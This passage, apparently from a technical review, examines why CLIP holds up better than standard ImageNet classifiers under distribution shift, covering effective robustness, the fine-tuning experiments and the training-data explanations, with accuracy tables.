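The ResNeXt-101 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with DeepAugment and AugMix meets both criteria. It classifies 52.1% of renditions correctly, against 42.5% for the plain ResNeXt-101, so $\tau$ is 9.6 points. Taori and colleagues calculate a $\rho$ of 11.2 points, so the baseline curve predicted 40.9%. The two measures differ because the plain network was already slightly above the curve.

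Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny pixel changes calculated to make it fail, gives more mixed results. One such network, which also had layers designed to remove noise from its features, had a $\rho$ of 22.7 on renditions but a $\tau$ of only 5.7. Most of its apparent robustness came from its lower ImageNet accuracy, which lowers the score that the curve predicts. On a test made from video frames, where a model must classify every frame in a group of near-identical frames correctly, adversarially trained networks had an average $\rho$ of 6.7. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average $\tau$ of −8.5, so ordinary networks did better on that test.

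Relative robustness, $\tau$, has no clear value for CLIP, because OpenAI did not make CLIP by altering an earlier model. The table compares CLIP with ResNet-101, but the two differ in nearly every respect. The measure works well for variants of CLIP. For instance, when OpenAI fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points but average accuracy on the shifted tests did not rise, so effective robustness fell while relative robustness stayed near zero.

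### What earlier models achieved by this measure

Before CLIP, large values of $\rho$ were rare. On ImageNetV2, the highest value among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50 was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of the full ImageNet's classes. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5 points. These values are small, but the whole drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is also small, so there was little to gain.

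There was more room for gains on ImageNet-Rendition, where the best model with extra training data had a $\rho$ of 29.1. A comparable estimate for CLIP is 51 points, taking ResNet-101's score as the baseline and assuming that the two models are also equally accurate on photographs of the 200 classes. The same approximation gives about 40 points on ObjectNet.

Training on more data did not reliably improve robustness. Several ResNets trained on either the full ImageNet or 100 million Flickr pictures had an effective robustness near or below zero on renditions. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 on ImageNetV2. So training set size alone can't explain any of these results. Taori and colleagues asked the team that built the Instagram collection how common renditions were in it, to find out whether artwork might explain its advantage, but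 had no figure when they published.

They also did the opposite and removed data. In one series they trained networks on a half, a quarter, and so on down to one thirty-second of ImageNet's images. In another they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the baseline curve. More images of the same kind made a network more accurate, but not more robust in this sense. The experiment covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and the researchers allow that the result might change with much larger ones.

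### How dependable the line is

Effective robustness is a reliable measure only if standard models fall close to the baseline curve, because if they scattered widely on a shifted test, a high score could be luck. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how common this close fit is, using more than 3,000 trained models and a range of tasks that included satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras.

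Older theory gave little reason to expect a line at all. Its typical guarantee has the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two kinds of data and $d$ measures how different they are. When they overlap very little, as photographs and pencil sketches do, $d$ is close to its maximum of 1 and the inequality allows almost any result. Two networks with equal accuracy on photographs could have completely different accuracies on sketches without breaking it.

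In practice, the models were much more regular than that. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which is very similar to the logit but converts accuracies using the bell curve. The $r^2$ was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. They also found values above 0.99 for several pairs of test sets built around CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years.

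The CIFAR-10 experiments are the most informative because the researchers could train so many models. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in the training set. Changing a model's size or optimisation settings, stopping its training early, or using from 1% to 80% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it.

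If the ordinary ways of improving a classifier only move it along the curve, better tuning or longer training probably doesn't explain why CLIP is 35 points above it. Training on different images is a more promising explanation, though the evidence from Miller and colleagues is mixed. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line in tests on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but they followed a different line on wildlife photographs. The fit for models without this pretraining was also much looser on the wildlife photographs, with an $r^2$ of 0.536.

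In some tasks, accuracy on the familiar data had no useful linear relation to accuracy on the shifted data. The clearest case is detecting the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new one. This variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Adding a common type of random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relation.

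The two accuracies can even be negatively correlated, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on other data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. Its formal proof is for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the networks discussed here.

This doesn't undermine the curves for ObjectNet, renditions and sketches, which Taori and colleagues measured directly. But researchers can't assume that a new test has such a curve without plotting it. The definition also reflects a choice to use ImageNet as the standard test for every model, including CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet.

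### The claim that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap

OpenAI's announcement summarised the result in one number: CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap in question is the distance between a standard model and an ideal one that loses no accuracy when the images change. On a plot of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, the ideal models lie on the diagonal. The share of the gap that a model closes is its effective robustness divided by that distance:

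$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\rho(f)}{\mathrm{acc}_1(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))} .$$

For sketches, the gap at CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is $76.2 - 25.2 = 51.0$ points. CLIP gains 35.0 of them, or 69%.

The diagonal is a sensible target only if the shifted images are no harder for people and are correctly labeled. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They mention possible label problems in ObjectNet, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after another researcher accounted for them. The target is probably a little too high for ImageNet-Sketch because the set contains faulty images.

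Radford and colleagues calculated the 75% from accuracy averaged over seven tests: the three main ones, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, and two sets of video frames. They plotted this against average ImageNet accuracy over the matching classes. "Up to" means that 75% is the best result among the CLIP models they compared, so smaller CLIP models closed less of the gap.

An average over such different tests hides how much CLIP's advantage varies. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 scores 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%, so CLIP closes about half of the 11.9-point gap. On ImageNet-Rendition it closes roughly nine tenths of the gap, based on the estimates above for photographs of the 200 classes. CLIP's advantage is thus greatest on the pictures that look least like ImageNet's, and smaller on ImageNetV2, which is a careful repeat of ImageNet.

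ImageNet-A is a somewhat questionable part of this average because it consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. CLIP scores 77.1% on it and ResNet-101 scores 2.7%, a difference of 74.4 points, but ResNet-101 is closely related to ResNet-50 and was bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at exactly the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Standard models below that point did little better than guessing. Above it, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A, even though the models had no special robustness. The low scores near the bend therefore partly reflect how the set's creators chose the pictures.

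OpenAI's announcement compares ResNet-101 and CLIP on five of the seven shifted tests, leaving out the two video sets. CLIP leads by an average of 41.2 points on those five, or 32.9 points without ImageNet-A. The lead is still very large, but the headline percentage would probably have been different with another selection of tests.

### How much room the scores leave

The three main tests also differ in how well they distinguish CLIP from better models. CLIP misclassifies 11.1% of the images in ImageNet-Rendition, or about 3,300, so halving its errors would add less than six points to its accuracy. Halving its errors would add about 14 points on ObjectNet and 20 on ImageNet-Sketch. Scores for models better than CLIP will therefore be close together on ImageNet-Rendition, where a two-point difference can represent as much progress as a much larger difference on ImageNet-Sketch.

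The highest accuracy a model could realistically reach is below 100% on each dataset. In a preliminary check by Barbu and colleagues, people scored about 95% on ObjectNet, 23 points above CLIP's score in 2021. ImageNet-Sketch appears to leave the most room for improvement, but its faulty images make some of that improvement unattainable.

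## The view that CLIP is robust because it was not fitted to ImageNet

Any collection of photographs has patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If ImageNet's pictures of some fish usually show it in an angler's hands, for example, fingers are good evidence for that fish on ImageNet but don't help identify a pencil drawing of it. A network trained on ImageNet's labels lowers its loss by using such patterns. This also raises its validation score, because the validation photographs come from the same kinds of search. Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to a dataset it never trained on. Its accuracy on ImageNet should therefore carry over to other pictures.

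They caution that CLIP can still rely on misleading patterns that its web images share with the test images. They add that its large and varied training set, or its captions, could have made it robust whether or not training on ImageNet makes networks fragile. As a first attempt to separate these possibilities, they fitted CLIP to ImageNet and measured the effect.

### Fitting a linear probe to CLIP

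Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to their best model, using ImageNet's training labels.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |

(CLIP's zero-shot score on ObjectNet is 70.0% here and 72.3% in the earlier table because these prompts use ImageNet's class names. ObjectNet's own names work slightly better.)

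The 9.2-point gain on ImageNet equalled about three years of progress at the time. It carried over only to ImageNetV2, a careful re-creation of ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and barely changed on the two video sets.

Even the gain on ImageNetV2 was no more than an ordinary ImageNet model would have made. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives a baseline curve for ImageNetV2 with a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 in logits. Zero-shot CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet, for which the curve predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points. The linear probe scores 85.4% on ImageNet, for which the curve predicts 75.8%, so its effective robustness is 0.1 points.

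On sketches, the rough line from the previous section predicts 38.1% accuracy for the probe, so effective robustness falls from 35.0 points to 19.3. Only 2.8 points of that fall come from sketches that CLIP used to classify correctly and now gets wrong. The other 12.9 points come from CLIP not improving as a standard model would have. In this literature, "losing robustness" often means falling short of the expected improvement, so a model can lose effective robustness while getting better on every test.

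The missing improvement is the best evidence for OpenAI's argument, since what the probe learned helped only on ImageNet-like photographs. It might have learned misleading clues such as the angler's fingers, a possibility that Radford and colleagues raise but say they cannot confidently resolve. The probe might also have learned ImageNet's boundaries between similar classes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of a pirate ship that zero-shot CLIP labels a schooner and a fine-tuned version labels correctly. That kind of correction raises ImageNet accuracy without relying on anything spurious, but it may do little to help the model classify a drawing of a banana.

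Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to labelled photographs, doubling the number per class from 1 to 128. These few-shot classifiers were more robust than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank as the number of photographs grew and was mostly gone with the full training set. Zero-shot CLIP was also clearly more robust than a few-shot probe with the same ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues conclude that high effective robustness seems to come from minimising the training data specific to one dataset.

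The few-shot result could also arise because a probe replaces CLIP's text vectors with new ones estimated from photographs alone. With only a few photographs per class, the new vectors may be worse for sketches simply because no sketches were used to estimate them. The encoder is unchanged, so the features that let CLIP recognise sketches are still there after probing.

### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

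Andreassen and colleagues at Google tested their networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data, instead of waiting until training had finished, as researchers usually do. Their main models were large ResNets pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. In one large ResNet, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2 by the end of fine-tuning, but some remained on ImageNet-Rendition and ObjectNet. The pattern did not depend much on the learning rate, the loss function or whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained. In experiments on CIFAR-10, an extra round of training on ImageNet before the final fine-tuning lowered the peak by about one point.

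Accuracy on the shifted tests usually still rose while effective robustness declined, but it rose more slowly than the baseline curve, as with CLIP's probe on ImageNetV2.

The ResNet also made unusual predictions at its peak. About 4.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison. The ResNet classified 237 of these correctly, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues found no common feature in the 237 pictures. These two models evidently make somewhat different errors from standard models, which tend to misclassify the same pictures.

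A network trained on a new task often gets worse at the old one, but preventing this forgetting doesn't seem to be enough to stop the decline in effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the CIFAR-10 training, accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network kept no more effective robustness than it did without them. Training with the original classes instead of new ones didn't help either. This is weak evidence about CLIP because the test used a small network and tiny pictures.

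### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse a network with two linear layers. An example with two inputs is enough to show the idea. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation follows their analysis.

In a toy example, an image is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. The encoder computes one feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the last layer multiplies it by $v$. The correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder is already perfect, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the network only needs $v = 2$. The training image is $(1, 0)$ and the shifted test image is $(0, 1)$. The correct answer for both is 2.

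1. A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts $v$ until the training image is right. This gives $v = 2$, and the prediction for the shifted image is correct too.
2. Fine-tuning starts with an untrained last layer, say $v = 0$, and adjusts $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. The gradient for each encoder weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Since $x_2$ is zero in training, $b_2$ never moves.
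3. The weights $v$ and $b_1$ rise together until $v b_1 = 2$. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Solving the two equations gives $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$.
4. The training image is now right, because $1.60 \times 1.25 = 2$. For the shifted image the network predicts $v b_2 = 1.25$, which is wrong.

The encoder now does part of the scaling that the last layer should have done, but only in the direction that the training data covers. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never passes through 2. Their theorem extends this to more dimensions, showing that throughout fine-tuning, error outside the span of the training data stays above a bound that depends on how far the last layer started from the right one.

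This suggests that fitting a linear probe first and fine-tuning from there would fix the problem. In the example, fine-tuning would start at $v = 2$ with no error, so no parameters would change.

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten distribution shifts. With a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fine-tuning scored 81.7% on ImageNet and the linear probe scored 79.7%. But the probe did better than fine-tuning on ImageNet-Rendition (70.6% against 52.4%) and ImageNet-Sketch (46.4% against 40.5%), and on average across all ten shifts (66.2% against 59.3%). Probing first and then fine-tuning averaged 68.9% and matched or beat both other methods on every shifted test.

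The measured changes in features fit the theory less well. In the toy example, features for images in the uncovered direction don't change. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a real network on animal photographs, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference has the predicted sign but is small. The two-step method moved both sets of features by about a twentieth as much.

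The theory also applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With features from a weaker pretraining method, fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on shifted animal photographs (71% against 66%). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of adapting a model on six other datasets and finds the reverse of the usual order, with linear probes least robust to shifts (61% on average) and full fine-tuning most robust (73%). The damage that Kumar and colleagues found therefore isn't universal, though weaker features or milder shifts might explain the difference.

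Feature distortion also can't explain the losses of OpenAI's linear probe on CLIP, since the encoder was frozen. It explains why full fine-tuning may do worse than a probe, but not why the probe does worse than the text prompts.

### Averaging the weights

If fitting to ImageNet necessarily cost accuracy elsewhere, a user would have to choose between the two. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to avoid most of the choice. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet in the ordinary way and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

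$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. Wortsman and colleagues used the same large CLIP model as OpenAI, with ImageNet's class names on every test.

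| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 60.9 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 58.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 57.9 |
| WiSE-FT with the linear probe, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 83.7 | 89.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| WiSE-FT with full fine-tuning, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 |

The averaged model in the last row outperforms both of its source models on all four tests. It scores higher than zero-shot CLIP by 10.2 points on ImageNet, 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 2.0 on ObjectNet and 0.4 on ImageNet-Rendition.

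The reason this works is fairly clear for the linear probe. The two models share an encoder, so averaging their class vectors is the same as averaging their scores. When they disagree, the averaged model tends to give the answer with the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier has larger margins on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier has larger margins on the shifted tests, so the averaged model tends to follow whichever is more accurate on each.

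It is more surprising that averaging every layer works, because networks are non-linear and the average of two networks trained from different random starting points usually does no better than guessing. The fine-tuned network apparently stays close enough to its starting point for averages of the two to work well, but Wortsman and colleagues do not establish the reason. The method also improved the robustness of a vision transformer trained on JFT's labels, so it doesn't depend on training with captions.

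WiSE-FT doesn't fully restore effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the curve from Andreassen and colleagues gives about 5.8 points for this zero-shot model, −0.1 after full fine-tuning and 1.8 for WiSE-FT. On sketches, the rough line gives estimates of 35, 18 and 24 points. WiSE-FT is still more accurate on sketches than the zero-shot model, at 64.7% compared with 60.9%.

### Later work on robust fine-tuning

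Most later experiments use the smaller ViT-B/16, and some change the training objective. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) recommends fine-tuning with CLIP's own contrastive loss, with the class names turned into captions, and reports that this consistently beats more complicated methods. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty on complexity. It blends pairs of training images in small steps, fits a polynomial to how the network's output changes from one image to the other, and penalises the higher-degree terms.

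Other methods limit how much fine-tuning can change the encoder. The simplest that Morelli and colleagues tested adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert r_{\text{ft}} - r_0\rVert^2$, where $r_0$ and $r_{\text{ft}}$ are the encoder's outputs for the same picture before and during fine-tuning. Their own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each output as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An entry may correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. SAE-FT allows fine-tuning to strengthen or weaken the entries already active for a picture in zero-shot CLIP, but penalises new ones.

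The zero-shot scores in the next table come from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), and one set of WiSE-FT scores comes from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). A dash means the source gives no ObjectNet score.

| ViT-B/16 model | Source | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples* | 68.3 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
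| Plain fine-tuning | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 52.4 | 40.5 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* | 81.4 | 65.3 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | 81.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Complexity penalty | *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* | 82.2 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | 82.6 | 71.4 | 49.8 | – |
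| WiSE-FT | *The Geometry of Robustness* | 82.5 | 75.1 | 51.6 | – |
| WiSE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 81.7 | 78.7 | 53.9 | – |
| Squared-distance penalty | Morelli and colleagues | 82.8 | 78.6 | 53.1 | – |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | – |

The three models in the plain fine-tuning rows were all trained on ImageNet's labels and ended within half a point of one another on ImageNet, yet their scores on renditions range from 52.4% to 71.3%. One likely reason for the lowest score is a randomly initialized last layer, which Kumar and colleagues warn about. Wortsman and colleagues instead initialize that layer from CLIP's text vectors, and others have copied their recipe. The learning rate also matters. When Wortsman and colleagues changed it by a factor of ten, ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.3 points, while accuracy on shifted tests changed by up to 8 points. If exposure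 to ImageNet determined robustness, these models should have had much more similar accuracy on the shifted tests.

The complexity penalty improves on plain fine-tuning in every column, but it is still worse than the zero-shot model on all three shifted tests. Contrastive fine-tuning adds 1.3 points on ImageNet and almost nothing on renditions. The methods that keep the encoder's outputs close to their original values, SAE-FT and the squared-distance penalty, do best. Both beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, renditions and sketches, and the difference between them is negligible. Morelli and colleagues say that the gain from the dictionary is marginal and that its main advantage is making the changes interpretable.

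WiSE-FT's two rows differ by 3.6 points on renditions, and one is below the zero-shot score, so averaging doesn't guarantee an improvement on every test. Small differences between rows from different papers also mean little, particularly since Morelli and colleagues took their figures for the older methods from earlier publications.

### Whether avoiding ImageNet creates robustness

These experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning tends to reduce the advantage of a model that is already robust. For OpenAI's argument to explain CLIP's lead, it must also be true that CLIP was robust in the first place because it was not trained on ImageNet. The evidence for that claim is much weaker.

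Andreassen and colleagues provide the most direct test. Besides the pretrained networks, they trained networks from random starting weights and measured them after every pass through the data. Early in training, such a network has had little time to fit ImageNet's peculiarities, so it should lie well above the baseline curve if limited fitting were enough for robustness. It didn't have significant effective robustness at any stage, on ImageNetV2 or on the equivalent test for CIFAR-10, whereas pretrained networks fine-tuned on the same data did. Their effective robustness also peaked higher after pretraining on larger and more varied collections, which is hard to explain if robustness depends only on how little the model has fitted the target dataset.

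Andreassen and colleagues' result with a zero-shot JFT model is more favourable to OpenAI's argument. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand and used the network without training it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same, even though it had learned from labels instead of captions. They take this as a sign that zero-shot use accounts for much of CLIP's robustness. However, JFT and CLIP's training set are both huge and varied, so the training images could explain the result equally well.

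On sketches, CLIP is about 35 points above the rough line before full fine-tuning and about 18 points above it afterwards. If both estimates are roughly right, around half of the advantage remains after training on all of ImageNet's labels, so that half must have another source. The Instagram-trained FixResNeXt was also fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its effective robustness on sketches is 19 points by the same estimate.

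WiSE-FT and the distance penalties preserve what the encoder learned from images outside ImageNet. A defender of OpenAI's view could reply that these methods succeed only because they keep the model close to one that never trained on ImageNet. That is true, and a good reason to fine-tune cautiously, but an encoder with random weights has also never trained on ImageNet, and staying close to it would preserve nothing useful.

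## The view that the variety of training images explains the gap

The part of CLIP's advantage that remains after fine-tuning may come from its training images. Fang and colleagues attribute nearly all of CLIP's robustness to those images. They examine five differences between CLIP and standard ImageNet models: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts and the contrastive loss. Only the kind of images has a large effect in their experiments. On this view, captions help only indirectly, by making it practical to collect varied images.

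### Ruling out the other differences

Fang and colleagues rule out the number of images as the cause of the gap because earlier experiments showed that networks trained on random fractions of a dataset stay on the baseline curve.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both an ImageNet label and a real caption. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, and an older release of the dataset lists the web address of every picture. They kept the Flickr addresses that belonged to the 1,000 classes, which gave 642,147 pictures, and retrieved the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then removed pictures that were not in the standard training set and about 14,000 with profane or offensive text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 pictures, a little over a third of ImageNet's training set. The median caption is 17 words long,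 and 94% of the captions contain the name of the class.

Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these pictures and captions. They then trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with their labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Share of the pictures used | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
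|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, real captions | 100% | 31.5 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| CLIP, real captions, OpenAI's text encoder | 100% | 38.3 | 15.5 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| CLIP, class names as captions | 100% | 50.5 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Classifier | 60% | 41.2 | 16.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Classifier | 100% | 48.7 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 10.8 |

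The classifier trained on all the pictures is much more accurate than the caption-trained model, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on fewer pictures. By interpolation between the 30% and 40% rows, a classifier with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 11.9% on renditions, 6.9% on ObjectNet and 4.1% on sketches. The caption-trained model is 2.2 points higher on ObjectNet but 1.0 lower on renditions and 1.4 lower on sketches, so captions gave no general advantage.

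The small lead on ObjectNet might be real. It appears again in the second row, where the model scores 11.6% and a classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy would score about 9.9%. But the two kinds of model were also trained with different optimisers and for different numbers of passes through the data, and a two-point lead is too small to support a firm conclusion.

Even models this weak could have shown CLIP's robustness, at least on sketches. The original CLIP's odds of classifying a sketch correctly are nearly half its odds on a photograph. If the caption-trained model had the same ratio, it would score about 18% on sketches instead of 2.7%.

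The second row reports a test of whether the model had too few captions to learn from. Fang and colleagues gave it OpenAI's text encoder, trained on all 400 million captions, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. Accuracy rose on every test, but effective robustness did not. For the third row, they replaced the captions with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone". This model slightly outperformed the full classifier on ImageNet but did worse on all three shifted tests.

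Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on an already trained CLIP model. They changed the class names, the number of synonyms and the number of templates (from 1 to 80), and in some runs surrounded the class name with random words. Some variations increased effective robustness, but only as much as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would.

Random guessing can increase effective robustness because of a quirk in the measure. Replacing half of ResNet-101's answers with random guesses would lower its accuracy from 76.2% to about 38.1% on ImageNet and from 25.2% to about 12.6% on sketches. The rough line from earlier predicts only 6.1% on sketches at that ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness would rise from zero to 6.5 points.

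The last possible explanation is the contrastive loss. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, needs no captions. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar features. Fang and colleagues tested SimCLRv2 and two related methods, SimSiam and SwAV, after pretraining on ImageNet's pictures. All three had little or no effective robustness. Unlike CLIP, these methods don't compare pictures with text, but the ImageNet-Captions models used CLIP's own loss and were not robust either.

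Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, were the one partial exception, so training method isn't completely irrelevant. When trained on ImageNet, they had more effective robustness than the contrastive methods, but they were still far less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave open why they did better than the contrastive methods.

### Training on YFCC-15M without a text encoder

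If the training images explain the gap, a network trained on images like CLIP's should be robust even when it learns from labels. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images that formed part of CLIP's training data. Their main comparison has a two-by-two design and gives the following results.

| Training images | Learning from labels | Learning from captions |
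|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | not robust | not robust |
| YFCC-15M | robust | robust |

YFCC-15M has no class labels, so they had to make some:

1. They trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone with SimCLR, ignoring the captions.
2. They searched each title and description for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. If exactly one class matched, it became the picture's label. Pictures with no match or several were left out. A picture whose caption mentioned a ruined church, for example, got the label "church".
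3. They fine-tuned the transformer on the labelled pictures as an ordinary classifier.

The search labelled 1.69 million pictures, or 11.4% of the set, but the labels were poor. One class had 280,351 pictures, another had one, and 47 classes, including the guinea pig and the totem pole, had none. Fang and colleagues sampled pictures evenly from the classes and stopped after one pass through the data because further passes lowered accuracy.

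The classifier still reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same image encoder, trained on all of YFCC-15M's captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. For comparison, interpolating between the ImageNet-Captions classifiers suggests that a classifier trained on ImageNet's pictures, with 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, would average only 12 to 14% under shift. (The range depends on whether the average includes ImageNet-A.)

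This is the best evidence for the view, since the classifier had no text encoder but nearly matched CLIP. It used captions only as a source of keywords. The image-only pretraining with SimCLR was essential, because training from scratch on the keyword labels gave at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. But SimCLR alone does not seem to explain the robustness, since SimCLRv2 had shown little or none after training on ImageNet's images.

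The experiment was also small. Its CLIP model reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best, and captions could become more useful with hundreds of millions of images. The closest large-scale evidence is the zero-shot JFT model from the previous section, which learned from labels and matched CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the easiest of these tests.

### Whether architecture can outweigh data

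OpenAI had found that the type of image encoder did not affect CLIP's robustness. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) re-examined this finding in *CLIMP*. They replaced both of CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary instead of relating every element to every other, as transformers do. They trained this model and several transformer versions on the same 12 million captioned web images.

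Shabtay and colleagues claim that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. The claim rests on a single test, ImageNet-O, where two versions of CLIMP scored 49.8% and 48.1%. A transformer-based CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times larger, scored 42.3%. ImageNet-O's creators built it to test whether models can detect that an object is outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is a different problem from recognising a familiar object in a drawing. Scores on it also vary a lot between similar networks. Two of the transformers that Shabtay and colleagues trained, which differ mainly in how they encode the position of each patch, scored 27.7% and 40.1%.

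The other tests give little support to the claim. RoPE-ViT and FlexViT are transformers that Shabtay and colleagues trained on the same captioned images.

| Image encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Rendition | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (CLIMP with Mamba-2 text encoder) | 43.5 | 37.0 | 46.6 | 27.0 | 49.8 |
| RoPE-ViT | 40.7 | 34.4 | 47.8 | 27.4 | 40.1 |
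| FlexViT | 38.3 | 32.8 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 38.1 |

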